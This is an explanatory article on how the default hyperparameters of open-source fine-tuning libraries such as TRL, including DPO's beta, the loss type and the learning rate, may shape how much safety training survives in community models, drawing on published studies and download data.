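# How the default settings of open-source training libraries shape fine-tuned language models

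## What a training library does and what a default decides

A training library is free software that trains an existing language model further. Widely used examples are TRL, Axolotl, Unsloth and LLaMA-Factory. Each library has many settings, and each setting has a default, the value used when the user does not choose one. Most settings concern memory, speed or record-keeping. A few control how far the model can change from its starting point, which words it learns from and how strongly each example affects it. These settings can alter how the finished model behaves toward its users.

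A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers set these numbers in stages. In the first, pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by international experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The base model that pre-training produces can continue almost any text, but it has had little training in answering requests and even less in refusing them. Developers train it to do both in a second, much cheaper stage called post-training.

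Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and behave acceptably. Some developers do much more of it than others. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tuned Llama 3 for safety in two rounds, with data meant to increase refusals of unsafe prompts and reduce refusals of borderline ones. Mistral released its 7B Instruct model with no safety-specific tuning.

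Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. "Open source" is a stricter term that normally also covers the training code and data. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller dataset, for example to adapt it to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. People can fine-tune open-weight models on their own computers, without sending sensitive data to anyone. Access to the weights also makes a model's safeguards easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall the weights after release. A community model is a fine-tuned version published by someone other than the original developer.

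### Ways to train, and a measure of drift

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the user supplies example answers, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Its most common form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular variant, compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt.

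Meta used SFT and then DPO for Llama 3's safety tuning. A hobbyist who later runs DPO on Llama 3 is therefore updating the same weights with one of the methods Meta used to train the model to refuse, usually with data on some other subject.

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning can change a model substantially. The standard forms of both penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, which is frozen and is usually the starting model. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of language models, the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human preferences stabilises training and preserves what the model learned in pre-training.

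A case with two outcomes shows how it works. Suppose that the reference model, given a certain harmful request, declines 90% of the time and answers 10% of the time. After training, the new model declines 60% of the time and answers 40%. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, weight it by the new probability, and add up:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.31

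If nothing had changed, the sum would be zero. If refusals had fallen only to 85%, it would be about 0.012. A shift six times as large (30 points instead of 5) therefore gives a divergence about twenty-five times as large. A penalty built on this measure is slight for small changes and heavy for large ones. Swapping the two models also changes the first sum, from 0.31 to 0.23. A real model spreads its probability over far more possible answers, but the calculation is the same, with more terms. The sum has no term for safety, so the penalty applies at the same rate whether a model drifts towards politer answers or dangerous ones.

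### One run from start to finish

TRL is developed by Hugging Face, which also runs the largest public repository of models and datasets. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for this method, opens with a "quick start" a few lines long. After loading the software, the code specifies only a model (Qwen3 0.6B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba) and a dataset (UltraFeedback, in a version arranged as pairs of answers), then starts the training. Hugging Face also provides a one-line command that does the same kind of job and requires only a folder name in addition.

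The library first downloads the model and the dataset. UltraFeedback consists of prompts with several answers each, and the preferences in the pairs come from scores that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave those answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. If the data are conversations, the trainer applies the chat template, which turns a list of messages into the exact text the model receives, with markers to show where the user's words stop and the assistant's begin. The trainer then splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and cuts off everything after the first 1,024.

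Next the trainer computes the loss, a single number that is high when the model does badly by the chosen standard. For DPO, the trainer compares the probabilities that the model and the reference model give to both answers in each pair. An optimiser then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With the default values, the trainer takes eight pairs at a time on each processor and goes through the dataset three times.

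Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many users train a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some of them, stored as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 correction to that block needs one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training a LoRA adapter in TRL takes one extra argument. Among the 49,982 adapter configurations that Taraghi and colleagues collected from Hugging Face's repository, 48,007 used LoRA.

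When training ends, the library saves the model, and the user can publish it with one more command. Upload is off by default, which prevents accidental publication, and so is evaluation. During training, the trainer logs the loss and other metrics, such as how often the model's implied ranking of a pair of responses agrees with the dataset's. It logs nothing about how the model responds to harmful requests, so users who want to know that have to test for it separately.

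The configuration behind those few lines has 137 settings, and the quick start sets none of them. Here are some of the values that the library supplies, together with the choice of reference model, which is a separate option:

| Setting | Default in TRL's DPO trainer | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Loss type | "sigmoid", the original DPO loss | How a preference turns into a correction |
| Beta | 0.1 | How costly it is to move away from the reference model |
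| Reference model | The model as it stood before the run | The point from which the loss measures drift |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | The size of each correction |
| Epochs | 3 | The number of passes through the dataset |
| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens | Where the trainer cuts off long examples |
| Evaluation | Off | Whether the trainer checks the model on held-out data |

Only 25 of the 137 settings are specific to DPO. The other 112 come from a general configuration class used for many kinds of training, and TRL's maintainers changed the values of four of them for DPO. One of the four is the learning rate, which they set fifty times lower than the general value. The three epochs come unchanged from the general class, so the table mixes values chosen for preference tuning with inherited ones.

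### Defaults, recommendations, hard-coded choices and recipes

A default is often not a recommendation. *Learning Multiple Defaults for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Pfisterer, van Rijn and colleagues, 2018) observes that developers usually pick default values ad hoc, to work well enough on a wide variety of datasets. *Rethinking Default Values* (2020) adds that different implementations of the same algorithm can have different defaults, which suggests that not every default was chosen as the best value. Both papers are about machine learning in general and predate the current libraries, but TRL has a clear example. Hugging Face recommends a learning rate of about 0.00001 for training adapters with DPO. The default is a tenth of that, and the manual's code for training an adapter leaves it in place, so someone who copies the code without reading the advice trains at the lower rate.

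A recommendation is a value that the maintainers advise. It affects only the users who read it and act on it, whereas a default affects users who leave the setting unchanged. The two can be the same, as with one of the rarer DPO losses, whose default is the value that the original paper recommends.

A hard-coded choice is one that the user cannot change without editing the library. TRL's handling of long examples has nearly become hard-coded. A setting still controls which end of the text to keep, but the only supported value keeps the start, and the maintainers plan to remove the deprecated alternative. Users can easily change the maximum length, but to keep the end of a long conversation instead of its beginning, they now have to prepare the data differently. Hard-coded choices affect even users who check every setting, so in that respect they are more powerful than defaults.

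A recipe is a set of values that someone has put together for a stated purpose, and it takes effect when a user copies it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes recipes for reproducing published papers. One of them, for a method related to GRPO, sets the weight of the KL penalty to zero because the original researchers did, citing a comment in the code discussion of a different library. The quick start is also partly a recipe. A newcomer who pastes its example adopts the UltraFeedback dataset, even though it isn't a default, since the trainer won't run until the user names a dataset.

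### The claim and its three premises

The claim under examination is that defaults act as alignment policy. By policy is meant a decision that settles, for many models at once, some question about how they behave, such as how much of their safety training survives. Nobody has to have intended it as policy. The claim depends on three premises, and it fails if any one of them does:

1. Many community models pass through few libraries.
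2. Many of the people who use those libraries keep the defaults.
3. The defaults change behaviour that matters for safety or values.

*TRL v1.0* (2026), the Hugging Face maintainers' announcement of the library's first stable release, gives good evidence that community models are concentrated in a few training libraries. It reports that Unsloth and Axolotl build directly on TRL, and that a "shifted default" in TRL could therefore become "someone else's incident". It also acknowledges that most deployments are private, which makes the full extent of TRL's use hard to measure. The premise would be false if most community models came from custom code, or if the libraries built on TRL replaced so many of its values that no shared setting remained. It would also matter much less if the few community models that attract most of the users came from teams with their own training software, even if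 many lesser-known models were trained with TRL.

The best precedent for whether users keep defaults comes from a different kind of software. In 2015 Xu, Jin and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, examined the settings of many thousands of customers of a commercial storage system, and checked their findings against several hundred users of the Apache web server and the MySQL database. Only 6.1% to 16.7% of the parameters had been set by a majority of users. Most of these users were administrators with more technical skill than the average person. The researchers also studied 620 cases of trouble, in which 17.5% to 53.3% of the errors, depending on the system, arose because someone had kept an unsuitable default.

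That finding is suggestive, but it may not apply to training libraries. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusions to system software, and they also found that users more often set parameters whose effects they can see from outside. The learning rate may be one of these, since a bad value can visibly ruin a run. The premise holds only if people leave alone the handful of settings that affect behaviour. It would be false if the people behind widely used community models routinely changed those settings, even if they never touched the other hundred and thirty.

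The hardest premise to establish is that default settings affect behaviour, because fine-tuning changes a model whatever the settings are. Taraghi and colleagues trained 235 variants of four open-weight models on harmless conversations and tested them on eleven categories of safety hazard. Safety often shifted even though the data were harmless. Adapters such as LoRA were generally safer than methods that train only an artificial prompt, but the starting model also mattered a great deal. Llama stayed comparatively stable, while Google's Gemma declined most in safety.

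This last finding counts against the claim, because the user of the quick start chooses both the model and the dataset. If those two choices account for nearly all of the change in behaviour, the settings that the library fills in matter little. The premise would be false if a model trained at the default setting and the same model trained at another reasonable setting refused the same requests and expressed the same values. Testing it requires runs that hold the model and the data fixed and vary one setting at a time.

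## How one library's defaults reach thousands of models

Someone who runs DPO with Axolotl is using at least three libraries, though they have usually chosen only one. Axolotl reads the user's configuration file and uses TRL to run the training. TRL relies on Transformers, Hugging Face's general library for loading, running and training models. TRL's page on the Python Package Index describes each of its trainers as a "light wrapper" around the Transformers trainer. Unsloth also runs on top of TRL and adds faster code that needs less memory.

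When a user leaves out a setting, Axolotl's value applies if Axolotl has one. Otherwise TRL's value applies, or the one in Transformers if TRL has none. A default chosen by TRL's maintainers therefore reaches Axolotl users only if Axolotl's developers haven't set their own.

### Downloads, users and models

When TRL 1.0 came out in March 2026, Hugging Face put the library's downloads at 3 million a month and compared it with eight rivals. Axolotl and Unsloth were not among them, because many of their users are already TRL users indirectly. Two of the rivals had no download figure. These are the numbers for TRL and the other six:

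| Library | Downloads a month | GitHub stars | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3,000,000 | 17,800 | DPO and many variants |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | DPO |
| Tinker | 363,300 | 3,000 | Low-level building blocks only |
| veRL | 101,600 | 20,200 | None |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | DPO and two variants, through TRL |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | DPO |
| OAT | 218 | 600 | DPO and three variants |

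TRL accounts for about 78% of the downloads in this table. The order is different by GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks. LLaMA-Factory has almost four times as many stars as TRL but less than a hundredth of the downloads. This may be partly because many of its users copy the code straight from GitHub, which the package index doesn't count. LLaMA-Factory also runs its preference training through TRL, so it competes with TRL less than it appears to, at least for DPO.

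A download is one copy fetched from the index, and most software projects fetch copies automatically. Developers' test servers often reinstall every package whenever someone edits the code, and a rented machine may reinstall them at the start of each session. Ten thousand automated jobs that each reinstalled TRL ten times a day would produce all 3 million downloads in a month. Installing Axolotl or Unsloth also fetches TRL, so the figure already includes their users' downloads. However, a company that keeps one local copy for a hundred engineers adds only one download. Hugging Face itself says Axolotl and Unsloth together have only "thousands of users".

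Model downloads have the same problem, but researchers have tried to correct for it. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs, counted at most one download per user per day, and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. They found that vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically downloads an old model, OPT-125M, during its tests, which inflates that model's apparent popularity. The 3 million in Hugging Face's announcement is not corrected in this way.

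The download figures are good evidence that TRL is the most widely installed library of its kind, but they can't establish what share of community models were trained with it. We couldn't calculate the number of models from even an exact count of users, because many training runs fail or stay private, and one enthusiast can publish hundreds of variants.

### Copies of the DPO loss

Defaults also spread when programmers copy code, and download figures don't include this copying. torchtune is a training library from the developers of PyTorch, the software on which most language models run. Its manual page *DPOLoss* credits TRL's implementation of the DPO loss and links to the exact version. In both libraries, the default is 0.1 for beta, which sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, credits the same TRL file in a source code comment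 and also uses a default of 0.1. The explanatory notes from torchtune and Cerebras give the usual range as 0.1 to 0.5, in nearly the same words, so the shared default is at the bottom of that range.

The credits make it much more likely that the number came with the code. The shared number alone would be weak evidence of that, since each team could have taken it from published work on DPO.

When a library's maintainers change a default, the change can reach projects that inherit the setting, but not projects that copied the old value. If TRL's maintainers raised beta to 0.3 in the next version, Axolotl users who upgraded would train at 0.3, unless Axolotl's developers had set their own value. The copies in torchtune and Cerebras would stay at 0.1 until someone noticed and edited them.

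### Counts of published models

The closest thing to a count of community models comes from crawls of Hugging Face's repository. Taraghi and colleagues retrieved the records of 834,963 models and discarded 1,814 with invalid entries. Of the rest, 50,465 (about 6%) had both a label for parameter-efficient fine-tuning (methods such as LoRA that train a small number of parameters) and the configuration file that an adapter needs to run. The researchers could read 49,982 of those files, nearly all of them for LoRA. This count excludes fully fine-tuned models, and the published tallies cover base models, methods and datasets but not training libraries.

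The tallies also show that many users don't name their dataset. The most frequently named dataset was listed for just 432 of these adapters, and a version of UltraFeedback arranged as pairs was listed for 257. Hugging Face doesn't enforce a standard form for this information, so both numbers are minimums and probably far below the true counts.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces which of 1.86 million models derive from which others. About 67% of the models had a model card, the page on which publishers describe what a model is for and what its risks are. Where both a parent model and its derivative had a card, the parent's was roughly twice as long on average. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

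That phrase appeared in fine-tuned models and adapters, but not in merges (blends of existing models) or quantised copies, which store the same model at lower precision. Laufer and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning libraries write the phrase. If so, a large share of fine-tuned models were made with libraries that write model cards, which supports the premise that a few tools are used to make many models. TRL, Transformers and some other tools write similar cards, so the phrase doesn't show which one was used.

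The automatic model card is itself a default, and outsiders can see when a user has left it in place. The Transformers trainer writes a card containing a hidden note with instructions to proofread and complete the card, then delete the note. If the note is still there, the user skipped at least the last step. This is only indirect evidence about training settings, though, because people may well take more care over a learning rate than over documentation.

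Laufer and colleagues also compared models' metadata, the short structured records that list details such as licence, language and library. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Shared tools would produce this pattern, but so would shared preferences, such as the drift towards English and permissive licences that the study also found.

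Downloads are concentrated in a small fraction of published models. When Longpre and colleagues applied a threshold of 200 downloads, they removed more than half of the 1.88 million models then available but only 2.4% of all downloads. The 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week between June 2020 and August 2025 accounted for about half of all downloads. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, found a similar concentration among 7,051 public LoRA adapters, 1% of which received 30% of the downloads.

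The reach of TRL's defaults therefore depends heavily on how people trained the few most downloaded community models, and nobody appears to have checked which software and settings they used. Some of those models involved no further training. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries between developers and users, and their work includes quantising other people's models.

### How many users keep the defaults

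Research on default settings is older than language models. Kesan and Shah (2006), in *Setting Software Defaults*, drew on law, computer science and behavioural economics to study how to set them. Many owners of home Wi-Fi routers, for example, kept the factory settings even when manuals and news reports urged them to change their passwords. People keep defaults because changing them takes effort, because they don't know the setting exists, or because they assume the manufacturer chose well.

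Effort is a weak explanation for why people keep a training library's defaults, since changing a value usually means typing one number. Ignorance and trust are better explanations. A newcomer can't study all 137 settings, and a default of 0.1 with a note about the usual range looks like expert judgement. But ignorance can also lead people to change a default. Someone who doesn't understand beta may copy a value from a tutorial, which is no better informed than keeping the default.

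The people who fine-tune models are also more technical than router owners, but that seems to matter less than one might expect. The storage administrators Xu and colleagues studied left most parameters untouched, and machine-learning researchers do much the same. In *Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research*, Simon, Kolyada and colleagues (2023) analysed 2,000 code repositories that accompany research papers and use one of three common libraries. They found that most of the available hyperparameters (the settings that govern training) were untouched, and that the papers did not reliably show how much tuning had been done.

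*A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (2024) describes a pilot study that recorded people's code as they worked on a prediction task. Experts mostly gave their models custom parameters, while students tended to use the defaults. The study was small and used conventional models such as decision trees, so it provides little direct evidence about language models. If the pattern holds for them, defaults would shape newcomers' models more than established teams' models, which presumably have more users.

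Keeping a default can also be sensible. In *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020) tested on 59 datasets how much performance a user loses by leaving a setting at its default. For some settings the loss was too small to matter, and sometimes the default beat a short automatic search. But they measured only how well the models did their tasks, so their results give no assurance about refusals or anything else they didn't test.

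### Counting the settings themselves

In Kliukovkin's census of published LoRA adapters for seven base models, the median rank (the width of LoRA's thin matrices) was 16. Of the adapters, 40.8% had rank 16, 20.8% had rank 32, 19.0% had rank 64 and 12.0% had rank 8. About three quarters applied LoRA to all seven main blocks of weights in each layer, and 9.5% applied it only to the query and value blocks.

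PEFT, the Hugging Face library that creates most of these adapters, defaults to rank 8 and, for common models such as Llama, applies LoRA only to the query and value blocks. Most publishers evidently use other settings, but many of them may be keeping those of Unsloth, which starts its users at rank 16 with all seven blocks. The roughly 40% of adapters at rank 32 or 64 match neither library's default, which suggests that their makers either chose a value or copied a recipe.

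This is some evidence against the premise that users keep defaults, but rank is probably one of the settings people change most. It appears in almost every LoRA tutorial, and users immediately see its effect on how much memory a run needs. Beta and the loss type are much less noticeable.

No comparable count seems to exist for beta, loss type or learning rate in published community models, mostly for a practical reason. An adapter's configuration file includes its rank because users need it to run the adapter, but the learning rate has no use after training.

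Much of the missing information is nonetheless public. The Transformers trainer saves its full settings in a file called training_args.bin next to the weights, and many users upload it along with the model. A researcher could collect these files, identify the library version that produced each one, and compare every value with that version's default. The researcher would need to open the files on an isolated machine, because they can contain hidden code that runs on opening. They would also need to limit the number of models per author, since ten authors supplied 32% of Kliukovkin's sample.

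A match between the file and the default still wouldn't show whether the user chose the value. Someone who settles on a beta of 0.1 after experiments produces the same file as someone who doesn't know the setting exists. Changes in the defaults could help separate the two cases. If the maintainers lower a default and the values in newly published models drop with it, users are inheriting the setting. If the published values don't change, users are choosing it or copying it from somewhere else. This test would cover only people who publish their models, but it would test the premise far better than an analogy with routers or web servers.

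### Who sets a default

The maintainers of TRL set its defaults, most of them in public. Anyone can propose a change to the code through a pull request, and others can comment before a maintainer accepts or rejects it. The reasoning behind a change can be modest. For example, users of the SFT trainer used to have to name the dataset column that contained their text. A maintainer then made "text" the default name, and Hugging Face explained in the release notes that many users already called it that.

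Choosing a default because it is already popular is sensible for a column name. It is riskier for a setting that affects behaviour, because the habits of early users become the starting point for later users. Surveys of practice would then find the value even more popular.

Since version 1.0, the stable part of TRL has followed semantic versioning, a convention under which the first number of a version goes up only when an upgrade may break existing code. Hugging Face counts a changed default as a breaking change, so a new default for beta should, strictly speaking, wait for version 2.0. By late August 2026 the maintainers had released twelve more minor versions, 1.1 to 1.12, none of which should change a default in the stable part.

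A changed default is harder to notice than a renamed argument. Old code stops with an error message when an argument is renamed, but if the default beta changes, the same code still runs and produces a different model. The stability promise protects users from such unnoticed changes, but it also keeps poor values in place for longer.

The promise covers only some methods. At its release, the stable part had trainers for SFT, DPO, GRPO, reward modelling (training a second model to score answers) and RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. Newer methods go into an experimental part, where the maintainers may change or remove anything without notice. To decide which methods to promote, they weigh how much work a method takes to maintain against how much people use it. Hugging Face's listed criteria don't include any test of how the resulting models behave. A trainer for distillation, in which a model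 learns to match a stronger one, has since moved to the stable part.

TRL's maintainers also prefer duplicated code to shared code, because methods change so fast that shared structures soon become obsolete. Large parts of the RLOO and GRPO code, for example, are almost identical line for line. When a setting is defined separately in each trainer, a maintainer who corrects its value in one must therefore remember to correct it in the others.

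### The gradient-accumulation error

An error that became widely known in October 2024 shows how one choice in shared code can affect many models. It concerned gradient accumulation, a way to save memory. A batch of 16 examples may not fit on a small graphics card, so the trainer processes it in smaller pieces and adds up the corrections, called gradients, before changing any weights. The result should be the same as training on all 16 together.

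It wasn't the same, because of how the trainers averaged the loss. Suppose that one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The average over all 100 tokens is:

(10 × 2 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.1

The trainers instead took the average of the two averages, (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5, so each token in the short piece counted nine times as much as each token in the long one. If the short answers in a dataset differ in kind from the long ones, for instance because the short ones are refusals, this averaging would give the short answers too much influence.

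Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) credits the researcher Zhaofeng with discovering the bug in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it three years later. Unsloth's developers then reproduced it by splitting the 16 examples in each update into different numbers of pieces. The loss was always higher with more pieces. They also compared the finished LoRA weights with those from training on all 16 examples at once. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of pieces increased, while they put the unavoidable rounding error at 0.0068. On 17 October they reported working with Hugging Face on a correction to its trainers. Hugging Face's current manual page, *Gradient accumulation*, describes a trainer that counts the tokens across all the pieces before averaging.

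The faulty averaging was hard-coded rather than a default, but it applied only to runs that used gradient accumulation, which Transformers leaves off unless the user turns it on. People whose graphics cards have little memory have the most reason to use it, although Unsloth's developers warned that training across several cards had the same problem. The episode is strong evidence of how widely one library's code can spread an error, but how much this error changed any model's behaviour is unknown, because the developers measured losses and weights, not refusals or values.

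Correcting the loss in more than one library caused a new error. Unsloth had already corrected it in its own library when Transformers did the same. For some models, including Qwen3 VL and Gemma 3, both corrections applied and the loss was scaled twice, until a later change at Unsloth switched one of them off. Users also found the changes hard to follow. In *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, jiosephlee asked whether people who write their own loss function now had to do the division themselves, and added that "it's not entirely clear to me what the issue is". The correction reached only users who upgraded, and it did not change models that were already published.

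## The preference loss and its beta

TRL 0.7.4, an early version of the library, offered two losses for DPO. The current version offers fifteen, and users can blend several in one run. The default loss is still "sigmoid" and the default beta is still 0.1, as in Hugging Face's manual for 0.7.4.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived that loss from the goal of reinforcement learning from human preferences. In that older method, developers train a second model to give a reward, r(x, y), to any answer y to a prompt x. They then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving far from the reference model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the language model gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. The goal is to maximise the average of

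r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

over many prompts and over the answers that the model itself writes. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, and β, or beta, is the price of each unit of it.

This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. To check this, rewrite the goal in terms of the formula. It becomes β × ln Z(x), minus β times the KL divergence between the model in training and the model in the formula. Training can't change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the maximum comes when the two models are identical.

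The model from the first section declines a harmful request 90% of the time and answers it the other 10%. If a badly built reward model gives 1 for answering and 0 for declining, the best model by this formula answers 23% of the time at a beta of 1, 45% at 0.5, and more than 99.9% at 0.1.

Computing Z(x) for a real model would mean adding up a term for every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by rearranging the formula to give the reward:

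r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × ln Z(x)

They then linked rewards to human choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It puts the probability that a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Both answers share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels out of the difference. What remains depends on one quantity, the log-ratio margin:

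m = ln(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))

The margin m is positive when training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The DPO loss for the pair is −ln σ(β × m), and the trainer averages it over the dataset. Training doesn't require a separate reward model or any answers generated by the language model along the way.

The derivation's exact solution covers every possible answer, but the loss uses the probabilities of only two answers per prompt, and the trainer never computes the KL divergence. The constraint is implicit, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, and enters only through the reference model. A run can therefore reach a low loss while the model drifts far from the reference model on answers that aren't in the data.

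### Beta in numbers

With TRL's default reference model, the two models are identical when training begins. Every margin is then zero, and σ(0) is 0.5, so the loss treats each pair as a coin toss. It treats a pair as 90% settled when β × m reaches ln 9, or about 2.2. The margin this takes depends heavily on beta:

| Beta | Margin for 90% | Growth in the preferred answer's odds over the rejected one | Average rise for each token of the preferred answer |
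|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 81 times | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 3.5 billion times | 5.6% |
| 0.01 | 220 | about 10^95 times | 73% |

The last column assumes two answers of 200 tokens each, with the margin spread evenly over all 400 tokens, so the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens fall in proportion. A factor as large as 3.5 billion is possible because the probability of a whole answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, and small changes to each multiply. At a beta of 0.1, a pair can be 90% settled after a fairly small change to every token.

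At a beta of 0.01, the even split is no longer possible. If the reference model gives the preferred answer's tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.8, that answer's log-probability is about −45, and it can't rise above zero. At least 175 of the 220 must then come from lowering the rejected answer's log-probability, which has no lower limit.

Beta mainly controls how quickly training eases off a pair as its margin m grows. The strength of the push on a pair is proportional to σ(−β × m), which starts at 0.5. When the margin reaches 22, this factor is 0.1 at a beta of 0.1, and the pair has lost most of its influence. At a beta of 0.5 it is practically zero, while at 0.01 it is still 0.45, so training pushes almost as hard as at the start. A low beta therefore permits more drift but doesn't guarantee it. A run with a small learning rate or little data may end before the margins are large enough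 for beta to matter, so two short runs at 0.1 and 0.01 could produce nearly the same model.

### Two descriptions of one setting

Hugging Face's current manual describes beta in two ways on the same page. Under the formula, beta "controls the strength of the preference signal". In the list of settings, a higher beta means less deviation from the reference model. The *DPO Loss* page in the manual for Twinkle, another training library, gives only the first kind of description, calling beta a parameter "controlling preference strength". In a comment in their own code, Rafailov and colleagues called beta the strength of the KL penalty.

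The first description is true in a narrow sense, because beta also multiplies every correction. The first correction is therefore five times as large at a beta of 0.5 as at 0.1. But TRL's default optimiser, AdamW, cancels most of that difference by dividing each correction by the size of recent ones, while the braking effect remains.

Someone whose model seems to be ignoring the preference data might read the first description, raise beta from 0.1 to 0.5, and get a model that stays even closer to where it started. A cautious user might lower beta to make training gentler, which would let the model move further from where it started. The second mistake is more worrying for safety training, since nothing in the run would look wrong.

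TRL's trainer for ORPO, a method without a reference model, adds to the confusion by using the name beta for the weight of the preference term. A higher beta in that trainer does strengthen the preference signal.

### Where 0.1 came from

The default beta of 0.1 goes back to an appendix by Rafailov and colleagues. They used a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000001 "unless noted otherwise", but a beta of 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts, a task for which they said they had not meaningfully tuned beta. Torchtune, Cerebras and Hugging Face's manual for TRL 0.7.4 all give 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range. The ends of that range are the two values in the appendix, so it probably came from one team's choices.

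Rafailov and colleagues did vary beta in a smaller experiment. They trained the 2019 model GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with beta at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Every 100 steps they measured how positive the reviews were and how far the model had drifted from the reference. At every level of drift, DPO earned more reward than the older reinforcement-learning method. The results support using beta to trade drift against reward. But the experiment scored only positive tone, so it gives no reason to prefer 0.1 for a chat model that should keep refusing harmful requests.

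Using the method well took longer than publishing it. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on post-training, recalls that people needed until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that worked. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert singles out "surprisingly low learning rates". One of the successes of that autumn was *Zephyr*, from a team at Hugging Face, which kept beta at 0.1 and halved the learning rate. The table compares these settings with today's defaults:

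| Setting | Rafailov and colleagues | *Zephyr* | TRL default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |
| Warm-up (gradual rise to the full learning rate) | 150 steps | 10% of the run | None |
| Pairs per update | 64 | 32 | 8 per processor |

TRL's default settings don't exactly match those of any run tested in this history. They match the original paper on beta and learning rate, but not on warm-up or batch size. The inherited default of three epochs happens to match the final *Zephyr* model. On a single graphics card, a default run makes eight times as many updates per pass through the data as it would with Rafailov and colleagues' batch size, and each update uses an eighth as many pairs.

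Later researchers mostly used values below 0.1. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists configurations for reproducing published methods, gives a beta for fourteen of the papers under the DPO trainer. Five use 0.1, three use 0.05, five use 0.01 and one uses 0.001. The lowest value in the old manual's range is therefore the highest in these recipes. The values aren't strictly comparable, because several of these papers also change the loss. The index's summaries mostly describe the methods' advantages in theory, win rates or benchmark scores. The summary of one method, which updates the reference model during training, also reports better harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4.

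If these recipes reflect good practice for scores, TRL's default beta is conservative about drift from the reference model. Moving it towards the research norm would allow more drift for everyone who doesn't set beta themselves.

### What the other losses change

The alternatives differ mostly in when they stop pushing on a pair:

| Loss | What it changes | When the push on one pair ends, at beta 0.1 |
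|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (default) | – | Never, but it fades; 90% settled at a margin of 22 |
| IPO | Aims at a fixed margin | At 5; a larger margin counts as an error |
| Hinge | Stops at a fixed margin | At 10 |
| Robust DPO, with 10% label errors | Corrects for wrong labels | Never; it falls to a fifth of its starting strength |
| Length-normalised | Divides each log-ratio by the answer's length | Never, but it fades; 90% settled at 22 per token |
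| DPO plus SFT | Also raises the preferred answer directly | The DPO part is as in the default |

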